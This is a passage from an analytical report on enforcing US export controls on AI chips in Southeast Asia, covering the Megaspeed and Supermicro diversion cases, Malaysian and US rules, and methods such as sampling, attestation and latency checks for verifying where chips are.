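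The alleged $7.5 billion in shipments works out at about $31,000 a chip, which is plausible for the H100 and H200 models that made up most of them. But the total is more than one and a half times the $4.6 billion of hardware that Bloomberg traced to Megaspeed's affiliates. Even if Megaspeed had sent all of that hardware to China and kept none for its cloud business, that would not account for the full $7.5 billion. Either other companies moved a large part of the chips, Megaspeed received much more than Bloomberg found, or The Information's figure is too high. Both totals are minimums and may cover different periods, so the comparison does not show which explanation is right. However, these figures do not justify attributing all 240,000 chips to Megaspeed.

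On 12 November 2026, Megaspeed's chairman and chief executive, Tan Yong Pong, said the company had engaged a US law firm to review its export compliance and make a comprehensive inventory of its graphics processors, the type of chip at issue. The inventory could be useful evidence if the firm compared serial numbers on the machines with the suppliers' delivery records and let someone else repeat the comparison. But Megaspeed, as the firm's client, can choose how much of the result to publish and may be able to claim legal privilege over the rest. An inventory made in late 2026 also would not show where the same chips were in 2024.

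Electricity supply offers a rough check that doesn't require access to the servers. Speedmatrix leased 18 megawatts of capacity from DayOne Data Centers, a Singapore-based operator, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. An Nvidia server with eight H100 chips can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 18 megawatts would run about 14,000 chips at full load. Megaspeed's $4.6 billion in imports would equal nearly 150,000 chips at $31,000 each, although that sum includes other hardware and newer, more expensive chips. One lease cannot account for these imports, but that isn't suspicious in itself because the company had other sites. An investigator would have to add up the capacity of all its leases, with the dates it occupied each site, and check whether the total could power the imported chips. The landlords have those records and less reason than Megaspeed to alter them.

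### The argument over the delayed listing

BIS was able to cut off Megaspeed's supplies without a conviction or proof of diversion. When it acted on 23 November 2026, it cited a "significant risk" of the firms "being or becoming involved" in diversion. It did not name the products or their intended recipients, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and Treasury departments made the decision.

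The seven firms are Megaspeed International, its parent Swiftdata, and Apex in Singapore; Speedmatrix, MSFusion and PT Megaspeed International in Malaysia; and Megaspeed (Thailand). The listing covers everything subject to US export regulations, though goods already in transit had 30 days to arrive. Alibaba called the listing of Apex an error and said it would use every legal route to challenge the decision.

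Critics in both parties ask why this took so long. By the end of June 2025, the Commerce Department had requested Nvidia's sales records and visited Megaspeed, and Nvidia had stopped selling to the firm. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, wrote to Lutnick on 15 November 2026 that his department had delayed restrictions despite repeated national security warnings, according to MeriTalk. Warren said the department had reportedly muzzled investigators looking into Megaspeed. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, proposed a bill to force a decision on listing within 30 days. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Lutnick on television, saying Commerce "had the pen", but President Trump later backed Lutnick.

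In their joint statement, the US departments did not explain the delay. Investigators sometimes hold back a listing to avoid alerting a suspect, who might destroy evidence. That can't explain the seventeen months after 24 June 2025, because Megaspeed knew of the US interest by then. A better explanation might be that the Justice Department asked Commerce to let the firm keep trading while the department traced the buyers, but there is no public evidence of such a request. BIS listed Megaspeed after weeks of press coverage and cited no new evidence, which suggests that it could have listed the firm earlier on much the same grounds.

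The listing's scope is also disputed. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, noted that it omits the footnote BIS usually adds to extend a ban to foreign-made items containing US technology. The omission matters because most advanced AI chips are made outside the United States. BIS rejects his reading and says it is now unlawful to export any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed, wherever the chip was made. According to a Commerce official, other rules already give the bureau jurisdiction over all AI chips shipped abroad. If so, the missing footnote would affect only other foreign-made equipment.

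Lutnick may have to answer for the delay in person. He had agreed to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December but then appeared to withdraw, and the White House then said he would appear later, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia's top lawyer faces Congress after CEO shifts scrutiny onto him* (2026). The committee has authorized a subpoena in case he does not appear on 17 December. A Republican senator has also demanded the Commerce Department letters that would show what it told Nvidia about Megaspeed, as Gioino (2026) reported in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*. The letters could explain why Jensen Huang testified that he learned of government investigations into Megaspeed "sometime in 2024", when the first contact with Nvidia in the US departments' account is the records request of May 2025.

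### A mechanism for sharing evidence

On 24 November, hours after the listing, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that his government was working with Washington on information sharing and on "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement". He repeated that Singapore would not enforce US controls but did not want companies to use the country to evade them. The Straits Times reported his remarks in *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. Senior-level talks had begun by 13 November, when Singapore's digital development minister, Josephine Teo, discussed the case with the US deputy secretary of state in Washington. Neither government has published terms.

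As Wong described it, Singapore would supply information and the United States would act on it. This fits their legal powers, because Singapore has the customs filings, company records and police powers, while the United States has the export rules. The arrangement could also let Singapore learn of US interest in a company earlier than it did in 2025, when it found out about US interest in Megaspeed by accident, only from the check itself. Much would depend on whether Singapore let BIS use its records for listings as well as for criminal cases, which are slower.

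The mechanism would not by itself solve the problem that held up Singapore's police, who needed information from the United States. Wong, asked whether Washington had done enough to help, said Singapore had requested some information and "not all of it was forthcoming". The two governments are still trying to establish who finally used the chips Megaspeed bought and to verify the documents behind the sales. Wong said Singapore does not have full information on where the chips ended up. Some of this information must come from Malaysia, which opened its own inquiry into Speedmatrix in November after first saying there was no inquiry.

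Meanwhile, the US Justice Department has subpoenaed the seller, Nvidia, as a witness, according to *Nvidia’s Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness* (Stanciuc, 2026). The subpoena should give prosecutors Nvidia's visit reports, including whatever its staff wrote about the servers they were not allowed to see.

The servers may soon move. On 24 November, DayOne began telling its lenders that it would end its relationship with Speedmatrix within 90 days, according to Malaysiakini. Another landlord, Bridge Data Centres, had already removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian buildings in February 2026 because of the US investigation. Both decisions protect the landlords but make the chips harder to trace. If nobody records the serial numbers before Speedmatrix clears the DayOne site, investigators will have to work out what was there from delivery records and electricity bills.

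## Malaysia: permits, seizures and conflicting official statements

Malaysia was the declared destination of the servers in the Megaspeed case, so much of the evidence that Singapore and Washington lack should be there, if anyone recorded it. Until November 2026, companies in Malaysia had few duties to tell the government who owned or used an AI chip. The statements ministers made about the case that month were hard to reconcile.

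### What Malaysian rules put on record

Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips. The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* reported that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, could bring in its servers without a permit. Customs would have had the importer's declaration, but no official had to approve the purchase or be told in advance which building the servers were going to.

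On 14 July 2025, Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) began requiring permits to export high-performance US AI chips, including re-exports and chips that only pass through Malaysia. Companies must notify the ministry at least 30 days before shipping, according to Bloomberg Law's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025). They must also tell the ministry if they know, or have reasonable grounds to suspect, that someone will misuse the chips.

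Smugglers will not apply for permits, but the rule lets Malaysian customs officers hold a shipment solely because it lacks one. Before July 2025, an officer who found Nvidia servers bound for China with accurate papers might have had no clear ground under Malaysian law for holding them. Re-export without a permit is now an offence in Malaysia too, which may help US prosecutors who ask for legal assistance.

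The Malaysian government knew least about who was using the data centres. Operators did not have to disclose their end users, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*, although people in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. Nvidia asks its cloud partners for some information about their customers and caps their Chinese business at 49 percent of services. Nvidia may therefore have known more than the Malaysian government about who was using the country's data centres.

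The table lists what could happen to a server declared for Malaysia and what would reveal each outcome under the rules in force before November 2026.

| What happens to the server | Malaysian chip rule that applies | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| It never reaches Malaysia | None | A comparison of Singapore's export records with Malaysia's import records |
| It arrives, then leaves under its true description | Export permit | The permit application, or an export declaration with no permit |
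| It arrives or passes through, then leaves under a false description | Export permit | An officer opening the crate, or a count at the data centre where it should be |
| It stays, but another company acquires it | None | Company records and serial numbers |
| It stays, and engineers in China rent it | None | The data centre's customer and payment records |

Singapore's police suspect that servers went on from Malaysia to other destinations. If the exporter described them accurately, Malaysian customs could detect the onward shipments by comparing declared imports with declared exports. If the exporter declared them as something else, the records would show the servers as still in Malaysia, and only a physical count would reveal that they had gone.

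In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their imports of AI processors and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Officials could then run the same check that Speedmatrix's leases allow, using metered power use instead of leased capacity. An operator that has imported 8,000 H100 chips should draw around 10 megawatts when they are all busy. If its servers never draw more than two megawatts, most of the chips are idle or somewhere else. Officials could not tell from the power data who was using the chips, though.

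### Ministers' statements, in order

In March 2025, the Malaysian government said it had found no evidence of diversion. Exporters did not yet need a permit, so the government had no permit applications to search, and the reliability of its statement depended on how else it had looked for diversion.

On 10 November 2026, after a weekend of press revelations about Nvidia and Megaspeed, the trade minister, Johari Ghani, said that Speedmatrix was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority".

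On 12 November, Singapore published its account of the case, and Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive (the company has since reinstated him, as National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) notes). The next day Johari's own ministry issued a quite different statement, saying that Speedmatrix "has never been cleared" of wrongdoing and that officials were working with customs to find out whether any of the chips brought into Malaysia had left again and, if so, whether they had left lawfully. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said the same day that there had been no indication of Megaspeed moving Nvidia chips out through Malaysia, and that neither Singapore nor the United States had made a formal request.

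The home minister, Saifuddin Nasution Ismail, told reporters on 14 November that police had been investigating since April 2025. The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026) reported his remarks the next day. Police wanted to know whether smugglers were using Malaysia as a transit hub and whether local proxy companies were involved. They were working under the Strategic Trade Act 2010, Malaysia's export control law, with customs, the central bank, the tax authority and the communications regulator. The central bank and tax authority could help trace who paid for the chips.

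### How the statements can all be true

Johari, the trade minister, denied one investigation, while Saifuddin, the home minister, confirmed another. They could both be right if the police were investigating diversion in general and had not made Speedmatrix a suspect. But Saifuddin also said that MITI was the lead agency and that police updated it regularly. Johari heads MITI, so he should have known on 10 November that there was an inquiry into the kind of conduct Megaspeed was suspected of. If he did, his answer was accurate about the company but misleading about whether such conduct was under investigation.

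His reason is also weaker than it sounds, because Megaspeed's landlord, Bridge Data Centres, had thought it knew enough to remove the company from its Malaysian buildings nine months before he spoke.

The accounts of foreign requests are harder to reconcile. Singapore's home affairs ministry said its police had asked the destination countries for information, while Anwar said Malaysia had received no formal request from Singapore. Singapore's request was probably informal. Police forces often ask each other for information directly, without a request for mutual legal assistance, and MITI said it was working "closely" with both governments. Another possibility is that Singapore asked about servers or shipments without naming Megaspeed.

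The absence of a request is evidence about what other governments did, not about whether a server left Malaysia. Washington might withhold a request to protect an investigation, as it may have done when it kept its interest in Megaspeed from Singapore. A government that waits to be asked will then investigate no further, and can truthfully report that it has received no request.

"No evidence found" is stronger evidence of compliance only if the search would probably have found violations had there been any. Reviewing export declarations is a poor way to find goods that smugglers mislabel. Inspecting the data centres is much better, and MITI does carry out verification visits. But the ministry said that any visits to sites where Speedmatrix was a tenant were part of its regular monitoring and should not be taken as clearing the company.

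It would help Washington most to hear that somebody had checked the servers and found them in Speedmatrix's racks, but none of the ministers claimed this. Malaysian officials are better placed than anyone to try this check, because BIS officers need Malaysia's consent to enter the buildings. The officials would need only a list of the serial numbers that Nvidia and the server builders delivered to Speedmatrix, which they would then have to match to the machines in the racks. They should finish before Speedmatrix leaves the DayOne site, which it has to do by about 22 February 2027.

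The government's present inquiry is narrower. On 19 November the deputy trade minister, Sim Tze Tzin, told Parliament that Malaysia would review whether chips had left the country and whether the shipments were legal under Malaysian law (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). The choice of law could determine the result, because the 200 or more shipments that Speedmatrix reportedly received between June 2024 and June 2025 all arrived before the permit rule existed. If some went on to China immediately and were accurately described, Malaysia might find that the exporter had needed no permit, but those shipments could still have broken US law. Whatever Malaysia concludes about legality, US officials will want to know which servers left and when.

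### The servers that customs caught

Malaysia has produced physical evidence of smuggling. On 15 October 2026, customs officers at the country's main airport intercepted 30 servers containing advanced AI chips. The shipment was worth about 50 million ringgit, or $12.2 million, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), an Associated Press report. The servers were being shipped from one Asian country to another without a permit and had been declared as electric components. The airport's customs director, Aspalila Ag Tuah, linked them to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including one in June in which officers seized 72 servers in the same airport's free trade zone.

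She declined to name the country of origin or the destination, so it is unclear whether the servers were going to China. No public evidence connects them to Speedmatrix. Because they were in transit, they had probably never been in a Malaysian data centre. The seizures confirm that smugglers were moving AI servers through Malaysia, but they are not evidence that servers were being diverted from its data centres.

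The seizures cannot show how many servers got through. Customs caught 102 in the two operations. If officers intercept half of all smuggled servers, smugglers tried to move 204, but if officers intercept one in a hundred, the total is 10,200. A rise in seizures could mean more smuggling or better inspection.

The syndicate's persistence is weak evidence of how many servers got through. A smuggler who loses the full price of each seized server and earns a 50 percent markup on each one delivered breaks even when customs seizes one in three. The syndicate kept shipping after losing 72 servers in June, so it presumably expected to deliver at least two for each one seized. But the markup is only an illustration, and the syndicate may have misjudged the risk or been spending a customer's money.

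To estimate reliably how common this smuggling is, customs would have to open a random sample of transit crates, including ones that look innocent. If officers opened 1,000 random crates declared as electrical goods and found servers in two, they could estimate that about one such crate in 500 contained servers, with a wide margin of error. Inspections based on tips catch more smugglers for the same effort, but their results can't be used for this estimate. A sample taken only at the airport would leave out shipments by sea and road.

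The seized machines may be more useful for tracing the supply chain. They should carry serial numbers, unless the smugglers removed them, and the manufacturer can match each number to the machine's first buyer. US investigators could then work forward from that sale while Malaysian police work back from the local company that customs has called in for questioning over its handling of the October shipment. Malaysia would have to share the serial numbers, but this is a modest request because they need not reveal an informant or a Malaysian company's customer list.

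The United States has also indicted the owner of a company called Earthmade. No court has yet tested the allegations. A prosecution covers one suspect's transactions, so it is no better than a seizure for estimating the total flow.

### What the United States now requires

On 16 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Interim final rules take effect before the public has commented on them. This one came into force on 19 November, and comments are open until 19 January 2027. It changes the position of Malaysian data centres in two ways.

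Anyone sending advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil now needs a US licence. BIS considers the risk of diversion through these countries higher than normal. The requirement also applies to transfers within each country, so Speedmatrix would need a licence to sell its servers to another Malaysian company, even if it were not already on the Entity List.

Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports its shipments to them each month. According to National Law Review (2026), the reports must name the parties, their parents, the destination and any further end users, and give the product, quantity, computing performance and date. Together with the licence applications for everyone else, these reports should give BIS a much fuller record of new chips entering Malaysia than Malaysia's own import rules require.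 However, National Law Review does not list serial numbers among the required items, so an inspector may still have a count of chips but no way to tell one from another.

Second, the rule restricts renting out computing power in every country. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that this will happen, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. Computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop, is exempt if the supplier files certain information with BIS.

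A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

This agrees with the figure of about 750 H100 or H200 chips that The Vanguard USA attributes to TechCrunch. That many chips would fill about 94 servers and draw a little under one megawatt. Speedmatrix's 18-megawatt lease alone could power almost 19 times as many chips. If half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts serves Chinese customers, they use around 700 megawatts, although not all of it runs AI chips. The threshold is low enough to cover any large Chinese tenant.

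A tenant could try to stay below the threshold by spreading its work across unconnected sites. The rule adds up the computing power of "linked" data centres, which share resources or balance workloads over a network, but counts unconnected sites separately. A Chinese company renting 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites would have 7,000 chips without crossing the threshold at any of them. It would have trouble training one large model across those sites, because the chips would have to exchange data constantly, but it could still run thousands of copies of a finished model.

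### Customer records as evidence

The rule helps verification mainly by making suppliers collect records. An exporter that wants to show it had no "knowledge" of a forbidden use should obtain and keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether Chinese companies directly or indirectly own or control those customers. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, the exporter must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) goes further, advising that a supplier in that position is presumed to know of a prohibited use.

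This partly solves the access problem. BIS can demand records from an American supplier, and a data centre in Johor that wants more chips now has to give that supplier some of the information in its customer files. As with the deadlines for end-use visits in China, withholding information has consequences whether or not the host government helps. But the supplier gets only what the data centre wrote down, and a Chinese customer can rent through a shell company in a third country. The rule covers such indirect access, including by a customer elsewhere that trains models for a Chinese company, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) points out, but it is hard to detect.

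Export controls continue to apply after delivery. If a data centre starts with local customers and later rents more than the threshold to a Chinese company, the owner, the operator or whoever makes the transfer must get a licence. Operators that were already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to such companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get one. After that, those that continue without a licence face "future export restrictions". BIS did not define "significant volume", but A&O Shearman suggests it probably means more than the same 12 million units.

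These operators may hesitate to come forward because BIS now says such rentals were already illegal. It relies on an October 2023 rule that barred sending advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China. BIS reads this as having always covered chips whose computing power a Chinese company would rent, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable.

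There are good grounds for that. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported a bill to bring remote access under export control law, which suggests that it doubted its existing powers. If BIS's new reading stands, a Malaysian operator that applies for a licence gives BIS evidence of its own past violations. BIS would probably learn more about Chinese tenants if it promised not to penalize rentals that its earlier guidance had appeared to allow.

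The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may also lack enthusiasm for its own rule. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign that US agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. BIS must still process the licences and review the records.

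### What Malaysia stands to lose

Data centres accounted for 95.8 billion ringgit of approved investment in Malaysia in the first half of 2026, or 43.9 percent of the total, according to The Straits Times. In 2021 their share was 0.4 percent. This growth gives the government an obvious reason not to scrutinise large data-centre tenants too closely. It has an equally obvious reason to satisfy Washington, because the data centres need American chips.

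YTL Power, whose parent group is an Nvidia cloud partner, lost an eighth of its market value, about 5.5 billion ringgit, in the week of 10 November, before the rule appeared, as investors tried to work out how much of its business depended on Megaspeed. Bankers told The Straits Times that about half of all financing deals for new data centres had stalled and might be delayed by up to six months. "The moment the US launches a probe on you, no lender will touch you," said one. Lenders can therefore withhold credit from a company long before any government proves wrongdoing, and they have a stronger motive than most officials to ask who its tenants are.

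Malaysian objections at that stage concerned what Washington might do. David Black, whose advisory firm has worked in the AI sector, expected higher compliance costs and argued that a total ban on chip exports would push trusted partners towards China. The rule did not impose a total ban, but its exemption for American companies partly supports his complaint. A Malaysian operator such as YTL now needs a licence for a server that an American competitor in Malaysia can receive without one, provided it files a monthly report. BIS could answer that its legal power over the American parent gives it a way to obtain the records if something goes wrong.

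Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister, saw an opportunity as well as a threat. He wanted MITI to have more oversight powers and Malaysia to build up local demand, so that its data centres would rely less on Chinese customers. Stronger oversight could also bring in more licences. BIS says it will decide applications case by case, considering how effective the country's export controls are and how well its government coordinates with BIS on enforcement.

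Under the rule, the US Commerce Department will also watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status under US export controls. It may also put foreign companies and individuals involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily bar exports to them. How officials interpret "tolerate" matters because a customs service that opens more crates will find more servers, and Washington could take the seizures as proof either that Malaysia is enforcing its rules or that smugglers find it convenient. If Malaysian ministers expect the second interpretation, they have a reason to open fewer crates. BIS could remove that reason by counting seizures, and the serial numbers that come with them, in a country's favour when it reviews licences.

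## The Supermicro indictment, and evidence taken from the chips themselves

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server builder Supermicro with conspiring to send servers containing restricted Nvidia chips to China. They allege that the conspirators also prepared a warehouse in Southeast Asia so that inspectors would find what looked like the missing servers. If so, a US officer with the host government's permission, the right address and a correct list of serial numbers could still have reached the wrong conclusion.

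### What prosecutors allege

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* is the fullest public summary of the indictment. Its account of the scheme consists of allegations, except for what one defendant has since admitted. The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded Supermicro, sat on its board and ran business development; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who was a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

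Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia, which they call "Company-1", ordered servers from Supermicro and declared itself the end user. After the servers arrived through Taiwan, Company-1 allegedly had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The department gives a separate figure for diverted servers only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth, about a fifth of the two-year total, allegedly went to China.

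Supermicro's compliance staff audited Company-1's stock in August 2025. By then the real servers were allegedly gone, and the conspirators had allegedly filled the storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas carrying serial-number labels. They allegedly reused some of the replicas for a Commerce Department inspection, which took place in December, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. When prosecutors announced the charges, they did not say whether the replicas fooled the auditors or the inspectors.

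Sun first denied the charges, but on 8 October 2026 he pleaded guilty to four counts covering conspiracies to break export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. A judge will sentence him in September 2027. Constantin reports in *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026) that Liaw has left the board and pleaded not guilty, and that Chang has not appeared in court. Liaw's trial has reportedly moved from November 2026 to March 2027. In *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, Patel (2026) attributes the delay to Liaw's lawyer disclosing that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena. Sun's plea is strong evidence that a conspiracy existed, but it does not prove that Liaw or Chang joined it.

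Supermicro is not a defendant. In March it said that the alleged conduct broke its policies and was meant to evade its compliance controls, according to iTnews' *US arrests Super Micro co-founder for allegedly smuggling GPUs into China*. In August it said that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme. If the charges are right, some of Supermicro's own people helped to falsify its records about Company-1. A controlling state that turns to the seller because it distrusts a foreign government may therefore be relying on the people who arranged the diversion.

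It is unclear how much a foreign government contributed to the case. Prosecutors cite encrypted messages and surveillance footage of Sun and another broker preparing the replicas. They thanked the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs, which handles requests to other countries for evidence and extradition, but did not credit any foreign government or name Company-1's country.

### What an inspector learns from a label

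An officer who matches every serial number to a list learns only that somebody has put the right labels on objects of the right size. To find out whether those objects are working servers, he has to run a test that a replica would fail.

Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that equipment works, look for signs that someone has moved the labels, and check the identities of the company's representatives against names submitted in advance. Switching on one server would probably have exposed the alleged deception, because nearly everything on display was a replica. A warehouse may not have the power supply for a machine that draws 10 kilowatts, in which case the officer would have to pick a server and stay with it while staff took it somewhere that did.

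The best test is remote attestation, which lets a modern AI chip prove cryptographically which device it is and what software it runs. The officer supplies a new random number, the chip signs it with a built-in secret key, and the officer checks the signature against the manufacturer's record for that serial number. A replica can't produce a valid signature because it lacks the key, and an old signature won't match the new number. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using labels as a first screen and attestation as confirmation, since attestation takes more time.

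### How many chips to check

Few inspectors could test every machine in a large data centre, but they do not need to. Suppose a share *f* of the chips on the inspector's list is missing. A chip picked at random is present with probability 1 − *f*. The chance that *n* such picks all turn out to be present is (1 − *f*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of finding at least one gap is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

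If 5 percent of the chips are missing, 59 random checks have a 1 − 0.95^59, or about 95 percent, chance of finding at least one missing chip. The number of checks needed depends heavily on how small a loss the inspector wants to detect.

| Share of chips missing | Random checks for a 95 percent chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 5 |
| 20 percent | 14 |
| 5 percent | 59 |
| 1 percent | 299 |

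The number of checks needed depends little on the size of the site. The same 59 checks are enough for 10,000 chips or 100,000, and 51 are enough for 200 chips with 10 missing. However, smugglers tend to move whole servers, so the eight chips in one server will usually be present or absent together. Checking all eight reveals little more than checking one, so the 59 chips should come from 59 different servers.

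The formula holds only if the inspector chooses the sample. A company that chooses which 59 chips to show will choose chips it still has, and the probability of finding a gap falls to zero however many it shows. The same happens if a host ministry decides which hall the officer may enter. Even if the inspector draws the sample fairly, sending the list a week ahead gives the company time to get those 59 chips back or copy their labels, so the inspector should draw the sample at the site on the day of the inspection.

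The sample must also come from a list of what the sellers delivered. If the inspector walks along the racks and picks machines he can see, he will never pick a missing one. An incomplete list can also hide missing chips. Suppose a company received 10,000 chips, 2,000 of them through a reseller whose sales records never reached BIS, and those 2,000 are now in China. The inspector would draw his sample from a list of the other 8,000 and find every chip he looked for, but his result would apply only to the chips on that list.

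BIS already has better records on the foreign data centres it has approved in advance as "Data Center Validated End Users", which must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. For other sites, Avellar and Grunewald propose extending the duty to keep inventories and creating a central registry of serial numbers and owners. Without records like these, a 95 percent figure would be more precise than the evidence supports.

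Weak checks also reduce the chance of detecting a loss. If an officer recognizes a replica only one time in ten, a 5 percent loss is as hard to detect as a 0.5 percent loss would be with reliable checks, and 59 checks find it about 26 percent of the time. Making each check harder for a replica to pass would be a better remedy than reading more labels.

A gap isn't proof of smuggling, because chips break. One study that Avellar and Grunewald cite followed 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing centre and found that technicians replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. If an honest company failed to record a year of such replacements, an inspector making 59 random checks would have about a 23 percent chance of finding at least one gap. The inspector should ask for repair records before drawing conclusions. The manufacturer can confirm those records, since it often takes faulty chips back.

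### Sending chips to an embassy

Avellar and Grunewald also propose that BIS draw serial numbers at random from the registry and tell the owners to ship those chips, within perhaps 24 to 48 hours, to a US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would check each chip and return it. A chip that was missing, late or tampered with would lead to an investigation or a site inspection.

This avoids the main weakness of the Megaspeed visit, when the inspectors were in Singapore and the servers were declared to be in Malaysia. US staff can examine a chip inside an embassy without asking anyone to open a data centre, and the company cannot choose what they see. The staff still have to guard against swapped labels and replicas, so the embassy needs equipment to power the chip and test its key. It also needs secure storage and trained people. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few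 places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

They expect the burden on owners to be small because data centres already swap out faulty chips, and BIS could lend replacements. The deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country when the request arrived. Forty-eight hours is a long window for Southeast Asia, which is about four hours by air from southern China. The proposed requirement to use a major courier helps, because the courier's records show where it collected the parcel. A smuggler might still retrieve one chip in time, but retrieving dozens from servers that a customer in China has paid for and is using would be much harder.

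### Measuring distance by delay

A third method limits how far away a chip can be by timing its reply to a message, without a visit or a parcel. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a reference server receives the chip's reply *t* milliseconds after sending a message, the chip can be at most 100*t* kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back.

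A reference server in Singapore might query a chip that is declared to be in Johor, 40 kilometres away, but may actually be near Guangzhou, about 2,600 kilometres away. The fastest possible round trip over fibre is 0.4 milliseconds to Johor and 26 milliseconds to Guangzhou. Real replies take longer because cables don't run straight, equipment adds delay and the chip takes time to sign its answer.

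| Fastest reply received in Singapore | The chip is at most | What this means |
|---|---|---|
| 2 milliseconds | 200 km away | It could be in Johor, Singapore or nearby Indonesia, and cannot be in China |
| 15 milliseconds | 1,500 km away | It could be as far away as Jakarta or Bangkok, but still not in China |
| 30 milliseconds | 3,000 km away | It could be in Johor or near Guangzhou |

The 30-millisecond reply does not prove smuggling, because the chip may be in Johor on a badly routed connection. The reference server should therefore send many messages and use the fastest reply, since congestion can only add delay. A smuggler can also slow the replies, but that only leaves the question open. To pass as a chip in Johor, the chip near Guangzhou would have to answer faster than light in fibre allows. Radio links and newer kinds of cable carry signals faster, at up to about 300 kilometres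 per millisecond, but even then the round trip would take at least 17 milliseconds, so a two-millisecond reply would rule out Guangzhou by a wide margin.

Attestation ties this measurement to a particular chip. The reference server sends a fresh random number and accepts only a reply signed with that chip's key, so a quick reply shows that something holding the key is close by. Without attestation, a smuggler could leave an ordinary computer in Johor to answer in the chip's place.

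The method is much better at showing that a chip is outside China than at showing that it is in a particular building. The delay would hardly have changed if Speedmatrix had sold its servers to another company in Johor. It also would not change if engineers in Shenzhen rented the servers over the internet.

### Chips that do not answer

A chip that is crated, in storage or switched off cannot respond to a location check. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that any diversion between export and installation would go undetected. Company-1 was supposedly storing its servers, which would have given it an innocent explanation for months without a response. Location software could have helped only if the buyer had to connect each chip within, say, 60 days of delivery or submit to an inspection. Even then, the $510 million worth of servers that allegedly left in spring 2025 would have reached China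 before anyone noticed.

Some legitimate customers will also keep chips off the internet for security. A chip that does not report could therefore be broken, in storage, on an isolated network or smuggled into China, and telling which requires other evidence. One missing report means little, but if none of the chips a reseller bought are reporting, that is a good reason to visit.

A determined opponent could also take over a reference server and falsify the timings, or extract a chip's key and put it in a device near the server. It could also use unusually fast private lines to beat a system that assumes ordinary internet speeds. Fast lines are the easiest of these to counter, by calculating distances from the physical limit on signal speed and placing reference servers close to the declared sites. A state with a good laboratory may be able to extract keys, but a smuggler with 10,000 chips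 would have to extract 10,000 keys unless all the chips shared a flaw.

### How good the methods are

Avellar and Grunewald rated ten methods by how reliably each would catch three kinds of opponent: state-linked organizations, companies hiding behind intermediaries, and brokers set up to resell chips. The table combines some of their categories.

| Method | What it tests | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
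|---|---|---|---|
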